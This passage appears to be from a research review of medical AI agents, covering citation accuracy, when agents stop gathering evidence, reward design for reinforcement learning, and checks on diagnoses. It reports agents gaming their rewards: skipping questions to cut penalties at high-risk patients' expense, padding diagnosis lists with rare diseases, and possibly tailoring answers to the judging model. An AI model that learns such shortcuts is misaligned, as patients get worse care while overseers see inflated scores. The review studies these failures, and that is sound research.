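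When a Llama model instead of the experts judged the contest's citations, all 17 systems scored higher, and their average rose to 89%. GPT-5.5 had erred in the opposite direction in the MedAgent-R1 study, so each automated judge needs to be checked against human experts before anyone relies on its percentages.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models relevant sections of US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked 222 questions answerable from those guidelines. Models had to support each claim with a word-for-word quote that was enough to verify it without opening the source. GPT-5-mini met this standard for 78.3% of its claims, Claude Opus 5 for 37.1% and GPT-4.1-mini for 13.2%.

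Claude Opus 5 had accurate quotes for 98% of its claims, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. In one answer, it advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the aspirin and the dose, but did not mention when to start. Longer sentences had this problem more often, though Opus 5 still did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

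Most of the missing evidence was in text the models had already received. When another model searched that text for it, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. These omissions make an answer harder to check, but they are less serious than inventing a trial result. Most models improved when instructed to quote support for every point of a claim, but this did not eliminate the omissions.

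The studies count support in different ways:

| Study | What the judge compared | Judge | Share supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | Each statement with its cited sources | Automated, with checks by doctors | About 70 |
| Ma and colleagues | Each sentence with each abstract it cites | Entailment classifier | 27–41 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Each sentence with each abstract it cites | Experts | 23–92 |
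| Zhang and colleagues | Each claim with its quotes | Language model | 13–78 |
| The same answers | Each claim with its quotes or, if they fell short, the sections provided | Language model | 29–93 |
| *MedAgent-R1*, three versions | Each claim with the search results it cites | Language model | 68–95 |

These studies agree that unsupported claims are common, but their estimates of the rate differ. Much of the difference probably comes from how much text the judge was given and whether partial support counted. For example, if a sentence combines facts from two papers, neither paper supports all of it, and a judge that checks each citation separately may reject both. *MedCite* (2025) avoids this by combining all the documents that a statement cites before judging whether they fully support it. Its judge can also record partial support, which the paper describes as frequent in medical statements.

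None of these other studies compares the same medical agent before and after outcome-only training. They make the 16.5% starting rate in the MedAgent-R1 study believable, but the evidence that such training can double the rate comes from one team.

In a separate task in the contest, systems had to find papers that contradicted a given statement. The best system had a precision of only 8.3% in the expert evaluation.

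## Stopping before the evidence is in

The agent that misreported the empagliflozin trial had stopped after one search. A developer can influence when an agent stops by prompting it to check whether it has enough evidence, as SEMA-RAG does, or by setting a maximum number of steps. In a trained agent, the decision to stop depends mostly on what was rewarded during training.

Stopping too early, or premature closure, accounted for about a quarter of the Deep-DxSearch failures that its developers analysed. An agent that stops too late wastes time and may put a patient through unnecessary tests.

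### Answering without reading

Some agents search and then answer without opening any of the results. Roh and Han (2026) studied this behaviour in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*. They used three general, non-medical test sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue) whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

The agent had a search tool that returned five short snippets and a read tool that opened the full passage behind a snippet. Roh and Han collected 12,000 trajectories, covering 1,000 questions from each test set under four conditions. In one condition, if the model tried to answer before opening a passage, the program running the agent rejected the answer and prompted it to open one.

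The table shows the rule's effect on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning effort. The middle columns cover only questions where the agent skipped reading when it was free to choose.

| Test set | Questions with no reading | Correct without the rule (%) | Gain with the rule (points) | Gain on all 1,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1 | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1 | 19.9 | 5.3 |
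| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5 | 14.9 | 9.4 |

The overall gains are about as large as the rescued questions alone would produce. An instruction in the prompt also reduced how often the agent skipped reading, but it did not raise accuracy as much as the rule did. Pasting the top passage into the agent's input, without a read action, changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets. Roh and Han suggest that the model makes better use of a passage when it has chosen to open it, though they don't regard this as settled.

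The rule was useless or harmful when the agent already read reliably. At medium reasoning effort, on 100 questions from each set, it changed accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent failed on eight questions it had answered correctly without the rule. Each time, it ran out of steps and gave a partial answer or none.

More thinking does not always lead to more reading. GPT-5 mini read more at medium effort, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read less when Roh and Han let it think for up to 1,024 tokens. Across the three test sets, the share of questions it answered without reading rose by 6 to 43 percentage points, and it got fewer answers right on each set.

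This rule only requires the agent to have opened a passage. An agent could satisfy it by opening one about the methotrexate interaction and still diagnose toxicity without a blood count.

### When another question is worth its cost

Researchers can't tell whether an agent stopped too early with a patient unless they know when it should have stopped. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulated clinical tasks for which the correct stopping point can be calculated.

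| Task | Decision | Findings the agent can ask about | Possible final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication refill | Whether to approve, change, deny or escalate a refill of a blood-pressure drug or anti-inflammatory | 12 | 5 |
| Acute diagnosis | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
| Dose adjustment | Whether to give no, reduced or full treatment to prevent blood clots | 6 | 3 |

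Each simulated patient has a hidden state. In the first two tasks, it is the severity of the illness (none, moderate or high), and in the third it combines the risks of clotting and bleeding. The patient also has a fixed set of yes-or-no findings, such as whether the heart tracing shows poor blood flow. The agent starts with almost no information, asks about one finding at a time, and then commits to an action. Its reward is

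R = U(μ, a) − 0.03n

where U(μ, a) is the value of action a for a patient in hidden state μ, and n is the number of questions. If the action is worth 0.90 and the agent asked three questions, the reward is 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

Murphy and Saenz set the values of the actions and the frequency of each finding themselves, so they could compute the best policy exactly. Before each question, this policy computes how every possible answer would change the best action. It stops when no remaining question is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03. For the acute diagnosis task, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

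This stopping rule is close to closed-loop verification, because the policy issues a query only when the answer could change its action. The agents were trained without this rule and had to learn from their rewards when to stop.

### How training drifts towards one question

The team trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, using GRPO with eight attempts per case. When rewarded only for the outcome, the model asked fewer questions than before training and often chose an intermediate action.

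One example is a high-risk patient with abdominal pain. The best policy asked four questions and chose emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. In six of 12 attempts, the trained agent asked only one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. Adding back the implied deduction of 0.03 per question gives 0.95 for emergency treatment and 0.20 for admission.

When several attempts in a GRPO group end in admission, one that asks a single question scores 0.17 and one that asks four scores 0.08, so training favours the shorter attempt. The extra questions raise the reward only if the model also learns to act on the answers by choosing emergency treatment, and until then the easiest way to raise it is to ask fewer.

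High-risk patients are also rare, making up only 2 of the 60 test cases for this task. If the agent scored 0.66 less on those two patients, its average over all 60 would fall by 0.022. Asking three fewer questions of every patient would raise the average by 0.09, before counting any harm to the other decisions.

That harm is considerable, because the findings also help to separate moderate cases from mild ones. The best policy scores 0.161 more than an agent that always takes the same action without asking anything. Careful questioning therefore earns a higher reward overall, but the agent settled on a shortcut before it learned to question well.

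### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz then added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden state. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(μ) ln p(μ)

The sum runs over the possible states, and p(μ) is the probability of each, given the findings so far. The credit for question t is the drop in entropy that its answer produces:

Φₜ = Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ

The training reward becomes

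R = U(μ, a) − 0.03n + λΣΦₜ

where λ sets the weight of the credit.

Suppose marrow suppression and a simple reaction to the antibiotic are equally likely explanations for the methotrexate patient's symptoms, so the entropy is 0.693. If a low white cell count raises the probability of marrow suppression to 90%, the entropy falls by 0.368 to 0.325. With λ at 0.2, this reduction adds about 0.074 to the reward, more than twice the penalty for requesting the blood count. With λ at 0.03, it adds only 0.011, so requesting the count lowers the total reward unless the result improves the final action.

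The agent gets no credit for repeating a question. It also can't get credit by sounding more certain, because the simulator calculates the probabilities. However, the credit is added to the total for the whole run, so GRPO favours runs that gather more information about the patient but doesn't identify which question helped.

Under this formula, the agent can lose credit for a result that undermines a confident diagnosis. If a normal blood count lowered the probability of marrow suppression from 90% to 50%, entropy would rise by 0.368 and the run would lose 0.074 in credit. Expected credit across a test's possible results is never negative, so training does not discourage such tests in general. However, it rewards the agent for becoming more certain, even when the finding does not affect treatment. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding a question for its chance of changing the best action.

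### Results across training runs

The team used the credit only in training and scored every agent with the original reward. For the acute diagnosis task, they trained the outcome-only and credit versions three times each, with different random seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations over those runs. The last column is the share of the 35 moderate cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward.

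| Agent | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case | Moderate cases solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 0.38 ± 0.18 |
| With uncertainty credit | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 0.67 ± 0.10 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward but lowered the reward on cases involving the patients in most danger, so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the agent had improved.

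The credit helped most clearly in the moderate cases. It changed the average reward only slightly, and the ranges with and without it overlap. The high-risk results come from two patients, so they can illustrate a failure but not show how often it occurs. One outcome-only run lost the only high-risk case that the untrained model had ever solved, and none of the credit runs did.

Even with the credit, the agent still asked too few questions. It asked about half as many as the best policy, and only 1.1 to 1.5 in the high-risk cases. The gain seems to have come from choosing better questions.

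### Asking too much

To get the agent to ask more questions, Murphy and Saenz tried training it in two phases. In the first, the agent could only gather findings, and its reward depended on whether they revealed the hidden state. In the second, it had to choose an action based only on those findings.

At its best point in training, this agent averaged 4.4 questions and solved both high-risk cases at least once in 12 attempts. Its reward on those cases rose to 0.248. But the share of mild cases it solved at least once fell from 0.48 to 0.04, because it kept asking questions when it should have stopped. By the end of training, it averaged 5.0 questions and the high-risk gain had disappeared. The team trained this version only once. They also picked its best point using the test cases, which inflates the results at that point.

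In the dose adjustment task, the number of questions is sensitive to the weight of the credit. The best policy averages 2.8 questions.

| Weight λ | Questions per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome-only) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The team estimated in advance that a weight of about 0.1 would work, since a useful question in this task lowers entropy by about 0.33 and carries a penalty of 0.03. That weight produced nearly the right number of questions, but the average reward was slightly lower than with no credit. Asking the right number of questions is not enough if the agent uses the answers badly. The task also leaves little room for improvement, because the best policy beats the best fixed action by only 0.075.

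### A careful model can become careless

The refill experiment started with a model that had learned from worked examples to ask an average of 2.8 questions. Outcome-only training cut this to 1.3. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The agent trained with uncertainty credit also declined, to 1.6 questions and a high-risk reward of 0.043. The experiment had seven high-risk cases and one training run per method.

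Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning could repair a known weakness. They trained a model on worked examples for acute diagnosis after removing 70% of the high-risk ones. On 14 high-risk cases out of 200, the model's average reward was −0.285. But in 12 attempts at each of the 14, it found a near-best solution at least once, so reinforcement learning had good behaviour to reinforce.

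Training with uncertainty credit raised the high-risk reward to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-best attempt fell from 100% to 14%. The agent learned to avoid the worst mistakes by asking less, and it rarely followed the right procedure any more. When the team removed every high-risk example, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no chance to reward that choice.

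The simulations leave out much of what makes stopping hard in a clinic. Findings are either present or absent, the simulated patient never gives an unclear answer, and no clinician checked the values assigned to the actions. All the results also come from one small model.

### Longer answers and fewer turns

An agent can also stop using its tools while its responses grow longer. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) describes a training environment with more than 3,600 tasks in ten clinical areas, 135 tools for jobs such as ordering tests and scoring severity, and 828,000 searchable medical passages. The reward covers accuracy, procedure, safety, format and coherence, but the agent receives it only at the end of a run.

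In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, average turns per task fell from 7.65 to 5.52, and accuracy fell from 56.9% to 49.3%. The model increasingly wrote one long monologue instead of using a tool, reading the result and continuing.

This version used self-distillation, in which a model is trained partly to stay close to a "teacher" copy of itself. The developers periodically replaced the teacher with the latest version of the model. Each replacement made the two identical, so the teacher then provided no training signal.

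Gradually updating the teacher slowed the loss of turns, though they still fell from 7.82 to 6.23. The final method also penalised long responses and gave the teacher hints about whether each run had succeeded. It kept the agent at 7.0 to 7.4 turns and raised accuracy from 52.6% before training to 61.1%.

The paper attributes the collapse to rewards that arrive only at the end. That is plausible, but these experiments add little evidence that an outcome-only reward by itself makes agents stop early. The measured drops in the number of turns come from the distillation experiments, and the successful version also received its reward at the end. Plain GRPO peaked at 62.0%, about three tasks more than the final method on a validation set of 307. Its problem was unstable response length, which swung between 7,700 and 10,800 tokens.

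### Choosing tests in pathology

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples and often need further tests, such as stains for particular proteins, to tell similar diseases apart. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. The model reads the patient's history and the microscope findings, lists possible diagnoses and requests tests. It gives a final diagnosis after receiving the results.

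The reward for a correct diagnosis at position i in the list is

R = e^(−i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−j/τ)

where the sum covers every position in the list. The setting τ controls how much a long list costs. At τ = 0.8, the correct diagnosis at the top of a list of three earns 0.73, and at the top of a list of ten it still earns 0.71. At τ = 1.5, the same lists earn 0.56 and 0.49, while a single correct diagnosis earns 1. Hua and colleagues used 0.8 before the test results and 1.5 afterwards, so that the model would consider many diseases at first and then commit.

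The model earned another 0.1 if a larger language model judged that its requested tests could distinguish between the diseases on its list. This reward is closer to closed-loop verification than the rewards for finding documents, because a test that separates two diseases can provide evidence against the leading diagnosis. Early on, the model learned to earn reward by adding rare diseases to every list or naming vague categories, so the team penalised such answers by 0.3.

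They trained on 959 cases and tested on 386 others. The table shows how often the first list included the correct diagnosis, and how often the model ranked it first after receiving the test results.

| Model | In the first list (%) | Ranked first after tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| Trained 7B model | 64.8 | 38.2 |

The trained model was as good as a much larger reasoning model at listing possible diagnoses but clearly worse at choosing one. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using test results to rule out diseases. The change in τ did help with the final diagnosis. Keeping τ at 0.8 throughout gave 32.5%, and a simple reward for including the correct diagnosis gave 31.4%.

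A simulator supplied the test results, using real ones from the case report where available. A language model given the true diagnosis generated the rest. The generated results may point to the right disease more clearly than a laboratory's would. The main evaluation also gave every model one round of tests, so it measured how well the models chose tests but not whether they stopped ordering them at the right time.

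### Planning treatment from a hidden record

In Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, the agent does decide when to stop. The team built the task from the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The agent sees a one-line summary of a patient and has five turns to request information from the record and recommend a first treatment. It can make several requests in one turn.

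GPT-5.2 scores each run from 0 to 5 on information gathering, treatment choice and reasoning, using the oncologist's documented plan as a reference. The information-gathering score falls if the agent recommends a treatment too early or investigates too much. The reward is the sum of the three scores divided by 15, minus 0.2 for any invalid request and 0.4 if the agent never makes a recommendation.

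The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds the scores before comparing attempts, so a well-researched attempt with the wrong treatment can get the same total as a poorly researched attempt with the right one. GDPO compares the attempts on each score separately and then combines the results.

On 142 test patients, the average reward was 0.339 before training, 0.571 with GRPO and 0.609 with GDPO. GPT-5.2, which the team did not train, scored 0.512. Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules:

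| | Reward | Information (0–5) | Treatment (0–5) | Requests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 0.573 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 9.4 |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.537 | 2.65 | 3.21 | 4.6 |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.600 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 37.8 |

The GRPO agent made half as many requests as the oncologists and had the lowest information score, yet its treatment choices were closer to the documented plans than theirs. This resembles the shortcut in Murphy and Saenz's simulations, although a reward for information gathering was supposed to prevent it. The GDPO agent gathered about as much information as the oncologists. Each method had only one training run, so the difference between them could partly be luck.

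GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. It made about 38 requests per case, and in 17% of runs on the full test set it used all five turns without recommending anything. The penalty for making no recommendation explains about two-thirds of its gap to the GDPO agent. With more turns, GPT-5.2 might have matched that agent.

The oncologists' treatment score of 2.91 out of 5 shows how loosely this reward measures good care. Doctors can reasonably choose different treatments, and the score measures agreement with the original oncologist's choice. GPT-5.2 was also the judge in both training and testing, so the trained agents may have learned to give answers that it scores highly.

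If the agent asked for something the record did not contain, the program returned the closest item it had instead of reporting that the information was missing. This matters for stopping because an agent trained this way gets no practice in recognising that a result does not exist.

### How far the results carry over to document search

Most search agents described earlier look for documents, whereas Murphy and Saenz's agents ask about a patient. Penalizing each action could lead either kind to skip useful steps, though DeepMed did slightly better on MedXpertQA when its reward discouraged extra rounds.

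The consequences of stopping early are different, though. An agent can often answer from memory when it hasn't read a document. Roh and Han's agent was right on 58% of the HotpotQA questions it answered without reading, using at most the snippets. But an agent can't recall a patient's white cell count from memory. Without the count, it can only go by how common each condition is, so its mistakes will fall mostly on patients with the rarer ones. The gain from making an agent read a passage is therefore no guide to the gain from making it wait for a blood count.

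Document search also needs a substitute for uncertainty credit, because nobody can calculate exactly how a PubMed article should change the probability of each diagnosis. *C-MIG* (2026), from Baidu, instead measures how much a retrieved passage raises the probability that a fixed copy of a model assigns to the correct answer. On four medical benchmarks, agents trained with this credit outperformed other retrieval agents trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike entropy credit, this method does not reward growing certainty about a wrong diagnosis. But a passage that casts doubt on a wrong diagnosis earns credit only if it also raises the model's probability for the right one.

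The best settings are unlikely to carry over either. A weight of 0.2 made the agent ask too many questions about dosing and too few about acute pain, even though both tasks came from the same team and used the same model. The step limit matters too. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, for general agents, the benefits of such training can shrink or reverse when the agent is allowed fewer interactions.

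Searching a patient's record has something in common with both tasks. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested three untrained models on the records of 100 artificial patients. When the models received the relevant parts of the record directly, working through a loop of up to 40 actions did not improve on answering in a single step. Searching generally added work without much benefit, except in diagnosis. All three models diagnosed better when they searched the record themselves than when they answered in a single step, by 0.14 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence for a diagnosis was scattered over many entries, and finding it was a large part of the task, although a search of the record can only return findings that someone has already obtained.

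## Testing a diagnosis before giving it

The evidence an agent gathers from across a patient's record may not be enough for a diagnosis. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* concludes that later versions of Deep-DxSearch must apply a stricter differential diagnosis (a comparison of the diseases that could explain the same findings) before closing a case. Other developers have already added checks, some of which could catch a wrong diagnosis and some only a made-up reference.

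### Five levels of checking

The working scale below sorts checks by what they test. The right-hand column shows each check applied to an agent's tentative diagnosis of marrow suppression in the methotrexate patient.

| Level | Check | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cited source exists | Medsafe's notice about the two drugs is real |
| 2 | The source entails the claim | The notice warns that the combination can suppress the marrow |
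| 3 | The agent compares the hypothesis with its rivals, using evidence that could refute it | The agent looks for findings that separate marrow suppression from a viral infection |
| 4 | The agent tests the hypothesis against further findings from this patient | The agent requests a full blood count |
| 5 | Someone follows up the outcome | The count recovers, or fails to recover, after treatment |

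Viral infection is a serious alternative explanation. Several viruses cause fever and mouth ulcers, and some also temporarily lower the white cell count, so a low count would fit both explanations. A fall in platelets and red cells as well would point towards the drugs. A swab from an ulcer could reveal a herpes virus, but a positive result would not rule out the drugs, because a patient with suppressed marrow catches infections easily. Following up the outcome has a similar weakness, since most viral infections pass without treatment.

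A wrong diagnosis can pass levels 1 and 2 because they test only the sources. Closed-loop verification becomes possible at level 3, if the comparison can change the answer. When the deciding finding is missing from the case, as the blood count is here, the agent needs level 4. The levels are separate skills, so an agent could order the right blood test and still cite an article that doesn't exist.

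Of the training rewards in earlier sections, the gated reward in *MedAgent-R1* enforces level 2 of this scale, and uncertainty credit encourages questions at level 4.

### Checking each reasoning step against guidelines

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) check a model's reasoning one step at a time. Their system retrieves evidence from clinical guidelines and other medical sources, and a trained verifier scores each step against that evidence. The verifier is a process reward model, and developers can use its scores as rewards in training or to choose the best of several answers.

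After each step, the verifier assigns one probability to a plus sign, for a correct step, and another to a minus sign. The score is

s = p(+) / (p(+) + p(−))

If the plus sign gets 0.6 and the minus sign 0.2, the step scores 0.75.

Suppose a model reasons that trimethoprim makes methotrexate more toxic, that this toxicity can suppress the bone marrow, and that the patient's marrow is therefore suppressed. Guidelines can confirm the first two statements. They can also confirm that ulcers and fever are warning signs, which makes the conclusion plausible, but they contain no information about this patient's blood. Med-PRM therefore works at level 2. It can find the step where a model's medical reasoning went wrong, which a score for the final answer cannot do, but it does not require the model to consider a viral cause.

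Combined with the verifier Med-PRM, the 8-billion-parameter medical model Meerkat scored above 80% on MedQA. That score measures how well the verifier helps to pick answers, but a verifier could do this while misjudging many individual steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests its judgment of steps directly by running the released Med-PRM on chains of medical reasoning and counting a step as accepted if Med-PRM scores it at least 0.5.

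### Checking a summary against the patient's record

A verifier can also use the patient's own record as its source. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, do this for discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Their system turns each patient's record into a network of linked diagnoses, medicines and test results. For every sentence in the summary, it retrieves the 20 most relevant items and their direct neighbours, and a language model assigns one of four grades:

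| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record states it explicitly | A matching diagnosis code |
| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | "Has diabetes", for a patient on long-term metformin |
| E3 | The record does not support it | An operation that appears nowhere |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | A different dose from the one prescribed |

To test the system, another agent planted errors in the summaries of 50 patients, which contained 1,103 sentences in total. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 90.9% of the contradictions after fine-tuning for the task, up from 43.0% before. Of the contradictions the fine-tuned model reported, 76.5% were real. The planted errors served as the answer key, and people who checked a sample by hand agreed with about 97% of the key's labels.

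Real errors look different from planted ones. Ye and colleagues ran the system on summaries that the medical model Meditron-7B had written for 25 patients, and the system flagged 45 of 154 sentences. It labelled 38 of these as invented facts, the type of error it had been worst at identifying in the planted test, with an F1 score of 0.11 out of 1. No physician reviewed the flagged sentences, so nobody knows how many were errors.

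CuraView would catch a summary that gave the methotrexate patient a normal white count when the laboratory had reported a low one. But if the hospital team had written "reaction to the antibiotic" in the record, as the doctors in *A deadly prescription* first believed, a summary repeating this diagnosis would get the best grade, E1. The network also contains no information about drug interactions, so CuraView could confirm that the patient took both drugs without flagging the danger. This is again a level 2 check, because it uses findings from the right patient but tests only whether a sentence matches the record, not whether the recorded diagnosis is correct.

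### Long records and correct citations

An agent that answers questions from a patient's record has to combine findings as well as match them. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues studied this in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026), using the records of 811 people treated in Munich over 25 years for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They tested several systems on 469 questions about 100 of these patients. Experts had agreed on a reference answer to each question.

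The agent plans its searches, searches again if the results are insufficient, and keeps structured notes. It chooses from 42 "skills", written instructions for reasoning about particular types of question, and can use fixed-rule calculators for clinical scores. The table shows how often each system agreed with the experts, in percent. The middle column covers questions that require applying clinical criteria to the patient's whole history, such as whether the patient is eligible for a treatment.

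| System | All questions | Questions applying criteria | Ten longest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in the input | 75.8 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Repeated retrieval | 75.7 | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| Repeated retrieval with the same skills | 79.0 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
| Agent | 80.1 | 66.9 | 76.9 |

Most of the overall gain came from the written skills, which helped the simpler system almost as much as the agent. The agent's advantage over the simpler system appeared in the longest records, though these came from only ten patients. Removing the calculators changed the agent's overall agreement by at most 0.4 points.

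Moll and colleagues also checked whether the cited documents supported the agent's answers. In a sample of 96 answers, the documents fully supported all 48 that agreed with the experts and 26 of the 48 that did not. A level 2 check would therefore have passed more than half of the answers that disagreed with the experts. Some of those 26 may have been acceptable. A haematologist reviewed all of the agent's disagreements in one run, judged about a third of them acceptable or ambiguous, and attributed about a tenth to mistakes in the reference answers.

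The same review found that the agent made errors on 57 questions (12.2%). Two experts had disagreed on 64 (13.6%) before settling on a reference answer. But 33 of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the expert disagreements, so the error rate alone would have made the agent look as safe as the experts.

### Searching for evidence about the rivals

A search for support rarely finds the evidence that would overturn a guess, as happened when Kim and colleagues' pipeline searched for parvovirus and missed ehrlichiosis. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER*, plan the search around the competing answers as well. Their method needs no training and works as follows:

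1. The model reads a multiple-choice question and records a provisional answer, the features that separate the leading options, the evidence it would expect if the answer were right, and brief reasons.
2. From these notes, it writes three queries with different roles. **Support** looks for evidence in favour of the provisional answer. **Distinction** looks for criteria that separate it from its rivals. **Feature** looks up what the important clues in the question mean, whichever answer is right.
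3. The retriever returns five textbook passages for each query, and the program merges them into a list of at most 15.
4. The model answers from the question, the options and the passages. It does not see its provisional answer again.

For the methotrexate patient, the agent might use the support query to check whether the two drugs together suppress bone marrow. It could use the distinction query to find how blood counts differ between drug toxicity and viral infection, and the feature query to find what mouth ulcers with fever can indicate.

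Chang and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked which disease causes severe anaemia at birth. Many passages describe diseases that cause severe anaemia, but only those that give the age of onset can settle the question. The model's first guess was wrong, but the distinction and feature queries found the evidence about onset that led it to the right answer.

The team tested four small and medium-sized open models. Their average accuracy on MedQA was 71.0% without retrieval, 69.1% with single retrieval and 75.0% with HYPER. On medical MMLU, it was 78.6% without retrieval, 77.5% with single retrieval and 81.1% with HYPER. GPT-4.1 judged 30.0% of the passage sets from single retrieval on MedQA useful for reaching the correct answer, compared with 82.1% of those from HYPER. As with other retrieval methods, stronger models gained less. On MedQA, HYPER improved the smallest model's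 score by 5.4 points over its score without retrieval, and the largest model's by 1.7.

The next table gives percent accuracy for both tests and all four models combined, split by whether the provisional answer was right.

| Method | First guess right (6,888 attempts) | First guess wrong (2,560 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 88.9 | 35.7 |
| Single retrieval | 85.5 | 39.3 |
| Several paraphrases of the question | 86.2 | 41.9 |
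| HYPER | 91.9 | 39.8 |
| HYPER without the support query | 89.4 | 37.9 |
| HYPER without the distinction query | 91.2 | 36.6 |

HYPER produced roughly 450 more correct answers than single retrieval, and about 440 of them came from questions where the first guess was already right. Its main benefit was to keep retrieval from turning a correct guess into a wrong answer. When the first guess was wrong, HYPER was barely better than single retrieval and worse than paraphrasing the question. In these cases, the final answer repeated the wrong guess 41.3% of the time. The distinction query still helped, as removing it lowered accuracy on these questions by 3.2 points.

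HYPER searches at level 3, but the answering model is not required to make the comparison. HYPER also relies on the model to propose the right rival diagnosis. The test questions listed the possible answers, whereas a real patient comes with no such list. When the team hid the list during planning, average accuracy on MedQA fell from 75.0% to 73.1%. If the model's first guess were a viral infection and its only rival a bacterial one, the distinction query would not mention methotrexate.

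### Changing the case to test the answer

Another way to test a diagnosis is to check which findings it depends on. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, built a system that does this with three agents. One agent answers the question. A second, the proposer, describes a hypothetical change to the case, such as a missing finding or a different treatment, and explains whether the original answer should stand. A third, the verifier, compares the proposal with medical literature and guidelines and marks it as pass, flag (incomplete support) or reject. If the system accepts the proposal, the answering agent rereads the unchanged case with the proposer's comments and may revise its answer.

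Suppose the answering agent diagnosed a viral infection in the methotrexate patient. In a level 3 check, the proposer might remove the new antibiotic from the case and point out that the agent's reasoning would not change, so the agent had ignored an important clue. Such imagined changes can expose weak reasoning, but they add no new facts about the patient.

The paper's general formula for training the proposer includes a reward for the verifier's approval. In the reinforcement-learning run that the paper reports for clinical data, which concerned predicting deaths in hospital, the weight on that approval was zero. The reward was

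R = 2c + d + 0.2e + 0.1f − v

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| c (correctness) | 3 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.75 if a right one stays right, −1 if a wrong one stays wrong, −4 if a right one becomes wrong |
| d (confidence) | The change in the log probability of the true answer, limited to between −2 and 2 |
| e (direction) | 1 if the proposer states whether the predicted risk should rise, fall or stay the same |
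| f (format) | 1 if the required parts are present and none gives away the outcome |
| v (violation) | 2 for an invalid output, otherwise 0 |

If a proposal turns a wrong answer into a right one and raises the probability of the true answer from 0.2 to 0.6, then c is 3 and d is ln 3, or about 1.1. With a valid and complete output, the reward is 6 + 1.1 + 0.3 = 7.4, whether or not the verifier passed the proposal. The proposer therefore learned from known outcomes in this run, so its results are not evidence that rewarding a verifier's approval works.

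The run raised accuracy from 73.7% to 84.2%, but it hardly changed how well the predicted risks separated patients who died from those who survived. The score for this separation rose from 0.754 to 0.755, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the accuracy gain must therefore have come from shifting predictions across the cutoff between "dies" and "survives".

A separate experiment tested the verifier as a gatekeeper. On 138 multiple-choice diagnosis questions, a small Qwen model first answered 48 correctly. Han and colleagues then compared five rules for deciding which revisions to accept:

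| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the verifier | 66.7 | 47 | 3 |
| Block revisions that the verifier rejects | 52.9 | 27 | 2 |
| Require a pass or a flag | 48.6 | 19 | 0 |
| Block rejected revisions, with one vote enough | 66.7 | 46 | 2 |
| Require a pass or a flag, with one vote enough | 64.5 | 41 | 0 |

The votes come from three separately trained proposers. The team also set separate thresholds for each rule, using other questions, so the rows differ in more than their use of the verifier. No rule that used the verifier was more accurate than ignoring it. The last rule made six fewer corrections but spoiled three fewer answers. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, though three answers are too few to show that it would hold elsewhere.

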